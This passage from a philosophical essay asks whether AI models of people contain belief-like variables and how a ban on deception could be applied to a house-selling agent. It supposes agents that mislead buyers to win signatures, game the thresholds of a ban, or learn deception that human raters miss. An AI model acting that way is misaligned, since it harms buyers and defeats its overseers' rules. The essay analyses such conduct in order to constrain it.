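The last column matters most, because a model that just became more likely to call people mistaken would improve on one version of a story and get worse on the other. This may have happened when DeepSeek answered questions about beliefs. Mistral's improvement is harder to dismiss. Pushing its activity in random directions had almost no effect, and the direction that Zhu and colleagues found using questions about beliefs also improved its predictions of actions, from 0.30 to 0.40 when the character was mistaken. We would expect this if Mistral used one representation of the character's belief both to answer questions about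 beliefs and to predict actions, though the effect on actions was modest.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how larger models answer such questions. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob, his container and his drink together. Asked what Bob believes is in his container, the model uses the labels for Bob and the container to find the label "first drink", then uses that label to fetch the word "beer".

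They tested this by copying Llama-3-70B's internal activity on another story into its run on the original story. The correct answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original story and tea, the first drink, in the other. When they copied activity from the late layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from certain middle layers, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both. So those middle layers carried the label "first drink" and not the name of a particular drink.

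The model also keeps a label for whether one character can see what another is doing. Copying this label from a story in which Bob could see Carla changed the model's answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to the name of her drink. In these stories, Bob may not know what Carla's container holds, but he is never wrong about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the same mechanism operates in the collection of stories that includes Noor's, where characters do have false beliefs.

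### Whose garage is it?

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts in which belief and fact conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that altering the part of a model's activity that controls its answer about Anna changed answers about the real cup almost as strongly. That part holds a colour, but doesn't control whether the colour counts as Anna's belief or as a fact.

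Other parts, which become active when the model reads the question, determine which colour it gives. When the researchers removed the part for belief from the model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96 per cent to zero. Removing the part for reality cut its accuracy on questions about the real cup from 100 to 2 per cent. Each removal had almost no effect on the other kind of question.

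If the agent in the garage case worked like this, the engineer would need to find both where it stored "garage" and the part that determines whether "garage" describes the buyer's belief or the house. A rule that changed only the stored word would fail the third check, because it would also change the agent's own picture of the house.

The models could also work out beliefs that the text didn't state. If Carol saw Anna paint a cup blue but didn't see Ben repaint it red, the models answered that Carol thought it was blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in about 99 per cent of cases. But Steele and colleagues asked the models only what characters think, and didn't test whether the same parts of the model affect predictions of what the characters will do. They also take no position on whether these states meet Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standards for calling an internal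 state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

### How fragile are these results?

Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that language models that passed standard false-belief tests often failed after small changes that did not affect people's answers. One explanation was that the models had learned shortcuts, such as repeating the last place mentioned in the story. To exclude such shortcuts, Steele and colleagues varied the order of events in their texts and always mentioned two colours in the tests of unstated and false beliefs. The models they tested with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) failed or relied on word order, but those with 7 billion succeeded. They also cite Trott and colleagues, who studied 41 models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knew.

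Even the models that succeeded could be sensitive to the choice of texts. When Steele and colleagues drew five samples of their texts about belief and reality, Qwen models with 7 billion parameters answered both kinds of question accurately enough on only one sample, while a model with 14 billion did so on all five. The part that holds the colour behaved much the same way in every sample, but all the texts came from a few simple templates. If an engineer used one set of sales conversations to find the direction that stood for "the buyer thinks there is a garage", they would still have to check that it meant the same thing when the agent changed its sales pitch.

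### Tracking several agents at once

In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on behaviour without any human language. The transformers learned to predict sequences produced by pairs of simple artificial agents. Each agent's response becomes the other's next input, and a hidden internal state determines how each agent responds.

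They first proved that any process with two streams of events can be presented as the interaction of two agents. The basic idea comes from the chain rule of probability. If one stream is *x*₀, *x*₁, … and the other is *y*₀, *y*₁, …, then

P(*x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁, …) = P(*x*₀) × P(*y*₀ | *x*₀) × P(*x*₁ | *x*₀, *y*₀) × P(*y*₁ | *x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁) × …

Each term for a *y* can serve as one agent's rule for responding to everything so far, and each term for an *x* as the other agent's rule. This works for any two streams. For example, the daily temperatures in Oslo and Bergen could be described as two agents responding to each other, if we allowed the agents enough memory. The theorem therefore guarantees that we can describe the streams in terms of agents, but not that there are any agents, let alone agents with beliefs.

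The description is useful when the agents in it are simple. Suppose five agents each have nine possible combinations of hidden state and latest action. A system that assigned a probability to every joint combination would need 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while one that tracked each agent separately would need only 5 × 8 = 40.

The transformers learned this more efficient method. With two agents, a simple readout of a transformer's activity recovered the correct probabilities for each agent's hidden state with a fit of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect. The information about each agent was in a separate *subspace*, a set of directions in the network's activity. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the transformer's estimate of one agent with an estimate based on a different history. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98 per cent of the way from their original values to the ideal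 ones for the new estimate, although it worked less well for some other processes.

These are excellent results, but the "beliefs" in the paper's title are the transformer's probabilities for what state each agent is in. The agents are tiny automata that don't have to represent anything. When a real buyer's hidden state includes a view about the garage, a system's uncertainty about the buyer will include uncertainty about that view, mixed with uncertainty about the buyer's mood, budget and wish for covered parking. An engineer who found the subspace for the buyer would know where to look for a belief-like variable, but would still have to separate belief from desire within it.

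The experiments support Dennett's idea that a predictor with limited capacity benefits from shorter descriptions. Here the shorter description was "several separate agents", which doesn't attribute beliefs to those agents.

Whether a system can represent agents separately also depends on what it can observe. Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the transformer, a form of *coarse-graining* (discarding detail). The hidden actions still affected the other agent, so an ideal predictor could no longer keep its estimates of the two agents separate. In one set of examples, it needed about 22 dimensions to model this simpler record, instead of 8 for the full one. The transformers' activity also became more complicated in all ten comparisons.

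A real sales agent would usually be in this position, because it would read the buyer's messages but not their conversations with neighbours, friends and the bank. Its estimate of the buyer might then become entangled with its estimates of everyone the buyer talks to, and an engineer might be unable to change one without changing the others.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a more direct attempt to predict people. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it in 2025 by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments involved choosing between options, learning from feedback or remembering things. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

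In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is progress towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". A theory of cognition should describe the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and so rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories of events to become easier to retrieve as time passes. They think Centaur could learn to predict people whose memories worked that way just as easily, so its success in predicting real people does little to explain how real memory works.

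They also point out that Centaur reads transcripts of experiments in which people may have seen pictures or had a time limit. Nobody had tested whether people given the written versions would respond as the original participants did.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse some of Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring from similar behaviour that a machine works as people do. They compared Centaur with other language models on the two-step task, in which participants make two linked choices to earn rewards. The other models had no training on the task and received only a description of its structure, yet some fitted the human data about as well as Centaur did.

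These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the human mind. They don't settle whether it contains belief-like variables, because a network can develop useful internal structure that nobody designed or has yet described. Centaur's accuracy doesn't settle this either. The four checks require looking inside the network, preferably with experiments that mislead some of the participants. Researchers could falsely tell half the participants that the left-hand slot machine pays more. They could then look for a state in Centaur that differs between the two groups, and test whether altering it changes Centaur's predictions about which machine people will choose, how much they will bet, and what they will tell a friend.

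Critics have also questioned whether Centaur uses information about the experiments. Some studies found that it kept most of its accuracy when it was given only a participant's previous choices, or when the instructions were missing. It might therefore only be continuing patterns, such as a tendency to press the same button twice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this explanation by training 14 smaller models on the same data and then hiding different parts of the text. Hiding what participants had seen and the feedback they had received removed about 76 per cent of what the models had learned, and left them performing worse than chance. So these models use the information that participants had, which any system that tracked participants' beliefs would need to do.

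Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants in familiar experiments as accurately as their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. Size mattered much more for new experiments. The average error scores of their eight main models differed by only 0.028 on the familiar experiments but by 0.244 on 18 new ones, where larger models did better. A belief-like variable would be most useful in new situations, because the same belief can lead a person to take actions they have never taken before. An engineer would therefore do better to look for one in a model that predicts unfamiliar behaviour well.

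### Networks small enough to understand

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took the opposite approach to Centaur in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), training networks with only one to four units. The networks learned to predict the choices of individual people and animals in tasks where some options earn more rewards than others. They often did so better than standard psychological models, and they were small enough for the researchers to plot how every internal variable changed after each choice.

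Some of the variables rose and fell with the subject's preference for one option over another, much like the "values" in standard models of learning from rewards. But they didn't always change as those models assume. For example, how much a subject learned from a reward could depend on how strong their preference already was.

A preference combines what someone expects with what they want. A rat may press the left lever because it expects food there and is hungry. In most such experiments the reward stays equally desirable throughout, so a network can predict choices without separating expectation from desire. To test whether it could separate them, researchers would also have to vary what the subject wants, for example by feeding the rat before some sessions. Until they do, these variables can't pass the fourth check.

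### When the designer supplies the beliefs

Other researchers build the separation in from the start. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places in a town. Each pedestrian prefers some places to others and has a belief about whether each one is open or closed. All the places are in fact open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

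The researchers trained a network on the pedestrians' routes and the correct labels for their beliefs and preferences. The network had to predict each destination from the current route and its estimates of the pedestrian's beliefs and preferences. This makes it easy to alter an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. When they changed the estimate so that a pedestrian believed a place was closed, the network became less likely to predict a visit there, though the effects were complex.

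The network infers a false belief mainly from changes in habit. Someone who has stopped going to a café they used to visit often may think it has closed, or they may be tired of the coffee. In the simulation, the labels determine which explanation is right, but nobody has such labels for real people. Doering and colleagues accept that without labels we can't distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something that merely correlates with behaviour.

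Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, did not use such labels. They used data on real people deciding whether to flee disasters such as wildfires. They chose which beliefs to include, such as "my home is in danger", and the system learned from people's actions who held which beliefs and when. They then compared its estimates with what people had reported about their own state of mind.

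Chen and colleagues' method had a difficulty that matters for any ban, because predicting behaviour didn't determine which way round to read a variable. Suppose a variable equals 1 for people who leave early and 0 for people who stay. The system would predict their actions equally well if all the numbers were reversed, so that 1 meant "my home is safe" instead of "my home is in danger". They settled this with a language model's representations of the sentences, so the variable got its meaning from human language.

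A system can be called a "theory of mind" without having any variables for beliefs. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026), the theory of mind module infers only a partner's intentions in a cooking game, such as the intention to pick up an onion.

### Does human language build folk psychology in?

The best evidence for belief-like variables comes from language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about what people believe. To continue a novel or a police report, a model has to keep track of who knows what. It may therefore have learned folk psychology from human authors, as a child might learn about dragons from stories, rather than discovered it while learning to predict people.

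An eliminativist can accept every result about Noor, Bob and Anna. These characters are fictional, so the models are tracking what a reader would say the characters believe, not anyone's actual beliefs. A model trained on enough accounts of demonic possession would probably learn to track what demons want, but that wouldn't be evidence that demons exist.

Researchers can measure how much depends on the vocabulary of belief. Steele and colleagues found that the part of the model that selects Anna's belief also worked when they replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced". So it isn't tied to a single word, although all of these are words for believing. A harder test would avoid such words. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses stories with two kinds of ending, "Dave thinks the book is in the" and "Dave looks for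 the book in the". With the second, the model has to predict an action, and the ending doesn't mention a belief. But even a model that did equally well on both would have learned about looking for things from writers who used folk psychology.

If a sales agent built on a language model uses a belief-like variable to choose its messages, the engineer can try to tie a ban to that variable, and its origin may not matter. The origin matters more for an agent trained only on brain scans and behaviour, which would have no human descriptions to learn from. ToMnet and the transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained are closer to that case, but ToMnet may have relied on distance, and the automata had no beliefs to represent.

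A more decisive experiment would train a system on recordings of real people that contain no language, including recordings of many people who had been misled. Researchers would then look for a variable that passed all four checks. Finding one would suggest that the pattern we call belief is useful even to a predictor that never learned the word. If a thorough search found none in a system that predicted people very well, that would support Churchland's expectation that a better account of people can do without beliefs. The engineer would then also have nothing in that system that a ban could easily be tied to.

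## How could a rule about belief be translated into a model that has none?

Suppose engineers search the house-selling agent's model of a buyer and find no part of it that tracks what the buyer believes. They could still keep the ban on deception in ordinary words and work out which brain states in the model correspond to believing that there is a garage. Researchers have proposed general methods for such translations. A serious difficulty is that some of these methods produce an answer even when nothing in the model resembles a belief.

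### A robot in a corridor

An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a better model of the world and its old goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

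A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same in either model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about the world, not the readings. For example, a rule against receiving complaints from buyers would still apply after any change of model, but an agent could obey it by misleading buyers so well that they never complained.

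De Blanc instead constructs a *translation map*, which gives each state in the new model a probability of being each state in the old one. The agent values a new state by averaging the values of the old states it might be. If *U*(*o*) is the value of old state *o*, and *φ*(*o* | *n*) is the probability that the map assigns to *o* given new state *n*, the translated goal is

*U*′(*n*) = Σₒ *φ*(*o* | *n*) × *U*(*o*).

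A computer program chooses this map, and a second one from old states to new ones, so that the two models make similar predictions. The agent can then predict the effect of an action directly in the new model, or indirectly by translating the current state into the old model, making the prediction there, and translating the result back. The program adjusts both maps until the two predictions match as closely as possible, and does the same starting from the old model. A state and its translation must also predict similar sensor readings. The program measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

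De Blanc tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| New cell | Old cells it might be |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 |
| 2 | Cell 2 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (probability 0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) |
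| 4 | Cell 3 |
| 5 | Cell 4 |

The translated goal gives new cell 5 a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the robot still heads for the right end. The split in the middle does no harm here because the original goal gave no value to old cells 2 and 3. If the goal had been to be in old cell 3, new cell 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

The map is less accurate than it looks. A robot that steps right from new cell 3 will certainly be in cell 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the far end about 0.50. No map can make a model of a four-cell corridor predict movement in a five-cell one perfectly.

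### Two folk states and three brain states

Here is the same method applied to the garage case, with invented numbers. According to folk psychology, a buyer either believes there is a garage or doesn't. Believers ask for a garage key with probability 0.9, and other buyers with probability 0.1. The agent's model has three brain states instead.

| Brain state | Probability of asking for a key | Probability that the map assigns to "believes there is a garage" | Value, if the goal is to keep the buyer free of this false belief |
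|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| *Y* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Z* | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The map fits exactly, because an even mixture of the two folk states gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the figure for state *Y*.

If the rule is a goal, the agent can treat the middle state, *Y*, as half as bad as *X* and weigh that against its other aims. A ban has to permit or forbid each message, so somebody must set a threshold, which the original rule doesn't contain. Suppose buyers sign with probability 0.7 in state *X*, 0.6 in *Y* and 0.4 in *Z*. If the ban covers only states to which the map assigns a probability of belief above 0.6, an agent trying to get signatures will look for messages that put buyers in *Y*. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop this, but would also forbid honest messages that happen to leave some buyers in *Y*.

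The 0.5 describes how well two theories fit together, not a juror's doubt or the buyer's credence. The agent may know for certain that the buyer is in state *Y*, and then no further evidence about the buyer will change the figure. A very different buyer could also produce the same number. Suppose that buyers in *Y* ask for a key with probability 0.9 but measure for shelves with probability only 0.1, while folk psychology predicts that believers do both with probability 0.9 and other buyers do both with probability 0.1. The best map still assigns 0.5, but it now predicts both actions badly. Engineers could distinguish the two buyers by the error that remains after fitting, which is zero for the original buyer and about 0.53 bits per action for this one.

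### What the method takes for granted

De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same when its model changes. This isn't true in the garage case, because the people who wrote the ban know buyers by what they say and do, whereas the agent estimates the states of their brains. Engineers would have to compare the two models on something both predict, such as the buyer's actions. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and a model of a brain would certainly be large.

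Colthurst (2013) objects that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct the map, because the evidence that leads scientists to a new theory tends to show how the new theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. This is fair for physics, but Churchland doubts that neuroscience will ever supply such rules for belief.

Colthurst also argues that a translated goal may not be what the agent wants. For example, a robot wants to get as far as possible along a line it thinks has ten positions, then learns that there are a hundred. If the map sends positions 50 to 59 to old position 5, the robot gains nothing by moving from 50 to 59 but a lot by taking one more step. A reader replied that de Blanc's maps use probabilities, so the value can rise smoothly. That answers the example, but Colthurst's more general point is that translating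 a goal requires "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth or simple goals. The people who wrote a ban would likewise have to decide how to treat states like *Y*, which they had never considered.

*Natural Latents* (2025) addresses when a translation must exist. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about everything they observe but explain it using different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's, and proves that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee this. If belief met the conditions, we could work out a buyer's beliefs from the hidden variables of any agent that predicted buyers just as we do. But an agent that models brains would presumably predict buyers better than folk psychology does, so the guarantee would not apply directly.

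### Testing a translation by intervening

A map that matches predictions may pick out a brain state that merely accompanies the buyer's behaviour. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a low-level one if changing the low-level model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change in the high-level model. In symbols,

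*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)),

where *L*ᵢ is the low-level model after intervention *i*, *τ* translates its states, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the high-level model *H*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small network that sees two pairs of items. It has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or neither does. Two of its hidden units compute

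*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are numbers standing for the first two items. If the items match, both units are zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. So "*h*₁ equals *h*₂" should correspond to the high-level variable "the first pair matches". To test this, a researcher runs the network on a first pair that doesn't match, but overwrites the two units with their values from a run in which it did. If the variable is real, the network should answer as though the first pair matched.

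In the garage case, the high-level model is folk psychology. Engineers could take the agent's simulation of a buyer who knows there is no garage and replace part of the simulated brain state with the value that part has for a buyer who has seen a garage. If the simulated buyer's actions all changed as folk psychology predicts, that part would be a good candidate for the belief.

The relevant part could be a pattern of activity across many neurons rather than a particular neuron or group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which researchers found no set of units that passed the test for the matching task. They found a pattern that passed after rotating the coordinates of a layer, so that each new axis combined the activity of many units. A brain could therefore have a variable for belief even if it mixes its information together a good deal.

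Causal abstraction also bears on what makes a state false. Suppose a network treats one odd pair as matching when it doesn't match. If our high-level model uses the variable "the pair matches", the network misrepresents that pair. If it uses "the pair matches, or it is that odd pair", the model fits the network perfectly and the network made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may have reason to prefer the simpler model even though it is less accurate, for example because it predicts better in new cases or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and corrects it, as the buyer would on learning that there was no garage. A ban on false beliefs depends on some such preference, since the most accurate model of the buyer might attribute no errors to the buyer.

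### Maps that find anything

The test becomes useless if the map between the two models can be as complicated as we like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that solves it. The main assumptions are that the network's internal states preserve all the information in its input, that each layer has at least one internal state that produces each possible output, and that the network is large enough.

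Roughly, an unlimited map can work as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs that produced the internal states, computes the answer the algorithm would give after the intervention, and selects an internal state that makes the network give that answer. The map itself then performs all the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must answer "Juana". The researchers looked for a variable that recorded the order of the names. Using a flexible map, they found one that passed every test even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. One of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map worked almost perfectly at every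 stage of training, while a linear map came close to that only once training was complete. So the success of a simple map can be evidence that a variable is real.

The theorem doesn't imply that anyone can learn the necessary map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. In another task, even the flexible maps didn't reveal a variable that stored the first item exactly. But an engineer who allowed any map could in principle find a variable for demonic possession in a buyer's brain as easily as one for belief.

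Restricting the search to simple maps doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for an absurd grammar rule in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones ("the woman are"). They found it using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity, one that distinguished men from women and another that controlled the verb.

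A more plausible variable, for carrying the one in addition, had the same fault. Changing it altered the tens digit of the answer as expected, but deleting the two dimensions that contained it reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model didn't normally use them, though networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. In a buyer's brain, one direction might record that the agent mentioned the driveway and another might control whether the buyer asks for a key. Engineers who used a map that joined them would appear to have found a belief. To guard against this, they should also delete the supposed belief and check that the simulated buyer stops asking for a key.

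Geiger and colleagues compare the 2025 theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation if we can interpret its states however we like. They accept that flexible maps reveal real ways to control a system, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new situations. To apply a ban on deception, engineers could fit a map using remarks about driveways, then test it on photographs, floor plans and comments from neighbours. A map that passed these tests might still fail on unusual messages, and an agent with the goal of getting signatures would have a reason to look for such messages.

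### Rescuing what people cared about

People don't usually stop caring about something when they learn what it is made of. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, or they could value the motion of particles as they had valued warmth. Yudkowsky calls the second response *rescuing the utility function* and recommends it as the default when something we value turns out to consist of something else.

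Yudkowsky admits that consistency can't settle the matter, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about moving particles. He appeals instead to people who haven't decided yet and who probably don't want to end up valuing nothing.

Eliminativists can accept this advice and still reject the rescue of belief, because they think that beliefs, like demons and unlike light, don't turn out to consist of anything. Yudkowsky has a further suggestion for such cases. Suppose people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that they valued caloric. After learning that there is no caloric, they should go back to their original feelings about warmth and ask what those feelings apply to now, rather than look for the most similar fluid.

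Whether the ban can be restated without belief depends on which part of it resembles caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. If Churchland is right that belief belongs to a theory, "never cause a false belief" may be a theoretical statement of an older concern about being tricked. The ban's writers could then restate that concern in other terms. But people may have no way of describing what is wrong with being tricked without mentioning what the victim thought was true.

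A rescued term may also correspond to more than one thing in the new model. Yudkowsky mentions people who valued "heat" and counted the heat of chillies as well as that of fireplaces. Neuroscientists might similarly find that one brain state controls what a buyer says about the garage and another controls what the buyer does. Whoever writes the ban would have to decide whether to protect both.

### The pointers problem

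To do what people value, an AI system has to connect the things in their model of the world with things in its own. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that this is hard because people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. People's values are therefore a function of hidden variables in their models, and some of those variables may not correspond to anything in the world. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, but an AI system can't make ghosts happy if there are none.

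The system may predict badly if it uses the human model, but the variables that people care about may not be defined in a better one. The agent in the garage case faces the same choice between folk psychology and its model of the buyer's brain.

Asking people to judge the results doesn't avoid the dilemma. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns which they prefer. People give low ratings to worlds in which they notice mass graves, so the system learns to keep mass killings out of the news. If engineers trained a sales agent by asking people which conversations looked deceptive, it could learn to deceive buyers in ways those people missed.

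An agent built on a language model may have learned from human language what people mean by "belief", and so may know which of its own variables matches the word. That doesn't guarantee that it will obey a ban on deception, because it could understand the rule perfectly and still choose its messages by how likely each one is to get a signature.

Another reply compares beliefs to ghosts. Most people who learn that there are no ghosts stop worrying about them and keep their other values. This works if ghosts play a small part in what someone cares about. But a family that justified honesty, hard work and much else by the need to please its ancestors' ghosts would have to decide which of these values to keep and why. Belief is closer to the family's case, since rules about consent, promises and fraud all refer to what people believe.

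Wentworth thinks the problem is sometimes less serious. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. If belief is a pattern of this kind, as Dennett argues, a sufficiently observant agent could find it.

### Translating a word that refers to nothing

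If eliminativists are right, de Blanc's method will still return a map. The probabilities for each brain state have to add up to 1, so the map must divide them between "believes there is a garage" and "does not", even if neither is a good description. The only warning would be a large remaining error, and someone would have to decide how large is too large. Causal abstraction can give a negative answer, but only if engineers restrict the maps before searching. Otherwise they will find a belief whether or not the model has any.

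Even a translation with a small error might not be safe to use. For example, a map from talk of demons to modern neurology might match "possessed by a demon" with certain kinds of seizure, because they predict much of the same behaviour. The rule "care for anyone who is possessed" would then become "care for anyone who is having a seizure", which is good advice. But "never touch anyone who is possessed" would become a rule against helping them. The map is equally accurate in both cases, so only someone who knew what each rule was for could tell which translation to keep.

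## What does a ban on deception protect, and does that depend on beliefs?

Engineers who can't find beliefs in an agent's model of people might still be able to restate the ban on deception if they knew what it was for. Philosophers disagree about its purpose. Some say that deception uses people in ways they could not agree to, some that it damages the trust that communication needs, and others that it makes people act against their own interests. Each account mentions belief at some point and also relies on other parts of folk psychology, which an eliminativist would want to replace as well.

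### Agreeing to what someone is doing

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, interprets this to mean that we must not treat people in ways they could not possibly agree to, whether or not they would mind. If you steal something I was about to give you, I may be happy about it, but you have still used me merely as a means.

Suppose someone borrows money and promises to repay it next week, but intends to keep it. The lender can't agree to this because she doesn't know what the borrower is doing. If she knows and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift or pretending to accept the promise rather than accepting it. Korsgaard concludes that people can agree to what someone is doing only if they know what is going on and have some power over it.

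The house buyer could not have agreed to the agent's use of the driveway remark, which would have stopped working once the buyer knew why the agent had made it. An agent without the concept of belief could apply a version of this test by comparing

P(signature | *s*, *m*) and P(signature | *s*, *m*, *e*),

where *s* and *m* are again the buyer's brain state and the message, and *e* is a full explanation of why the agent chose that message. If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the message may have depended on the buyer's ignorance. But the buyer might also refuse to sign because it is unsettling to learn that a machine has been modelling their brain. And an explanation in a language that the buyer can't read would change nothing, so the test has to require that the buyer understands it.

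Korsgaard compares a deceiver to someone looking for the right levers on a machine, which describes the agent in the garage case well. An eliminativist will answer that the buyer's brain is a machine, and that honest messages pull levers too. To explain how honest messages differ from deceptive ones, Korsgaard needs to distinguish causing a decision from giving someone a reason for it. Her account therefore relies on knowledge, agreement, choice and reasons as well as belief.

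It also forbids too much. *Lying, Deception and Kant* describes a woman hiding in the bushes from a murderer with a shotgun. She props her hat on a stick a yard away so he will aim at the wrong place. According to the paper, Kant's principles condemn this exactly as they condemn lying, though she surely does nothing wrong. Korsgaard accepts that morality sometimes permits, or even requires, what would be wrong in an ideal world, and proposes special principles for dealing with evil.

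### Trust

An account based on trust handles the case of the woman with the hat better, because she says nothing and betrays nobody's trust. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, argues that people need to be able to rely on what others tell them, especially during conflicts, when the alternative may be violence. If a liar's motive were public and generally accepted, it would give people no good reason to trust speakers. For Shiffrin, this makes a lie wrong even if it deceives nobody.

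In *Speech Matters*, a review of Shiffrin's book of the same name, Simpson thinks Shiffrin exaggerates the danger. If communities can rebuild relations with violent people, they can surely rebuild them with liars. Lying to a murderer might then be justified more often than Shiffrin allows.

An eliminativist could try to replace trust with reliability. People respond to the sentence "there is a garage" because there usually is a garage when someone says it. If agents often say it when there is no garage, people will eventually stop responding to it. This explanation doesn't mention belief, but it is a prediction about what happens when lying becomes common, and Shiffrin denies that her argument depends on such predictions. She would still condemn a single undiscovered lie, even though it hardly affects how people respond to sentences. Her account relies on sincerity, which means saying what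 one believes, and on good reasons for trusting someone.

It also doesn't settle the garage case, because the remark about the driveway was true. Shiffrin treats deception as a separate and harder question, since it also concerns silence, omissions and what speakers should expect listeners to conclude. She starts from the value of "accurate mental contents" and asks whether the speaker or the listener is responsible for them. The agent seems responsible here, because the buyer asked about parking and the agent predicted the effect of its answer. If the buyer had inferred a garage from the colour of the front door, the buyer would probably have been responsible for the mistake.

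"Mental contents" covers more than beliefs. An eliminativist who thinks the brain represents things, though not in the way folk psychology supposes, might accept it. One who also gives up truth and falsity would have to explain what "accurate" means.

### Acting against one's own interests

The buyer's most obvious complaint is about money. Suppose the house costs $300,000 and would be worth $310,000 to the buyer with a garage but only $280,000 without one. The buyer expects to gain $10,000 by signing but loses $20,000.

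*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models games in which one player bluffs another, measures this kind of harm as *regret*, the difference between what the victim can expect from their choice and what they could have expected if they had seen through the bluff. A buyer who saw through the remark would have walked away and lost nothing, so the regret is $20,000.

This figure is the difference between two payoffs, and we can state it without mentioning belief. But the payoffs depend on what the buyer wants. Similarly, Abdulhai and colleagues give the listener in their formal model rewards as well as beliefs, and assume the listener chooses whatever has the highest expected reward. Eliminativists reject desires as well as beliefs, and some theories of the predictive brain cast more doubt on desire than on belief. An account that relies on desire instead of belief may therefore be no safer.

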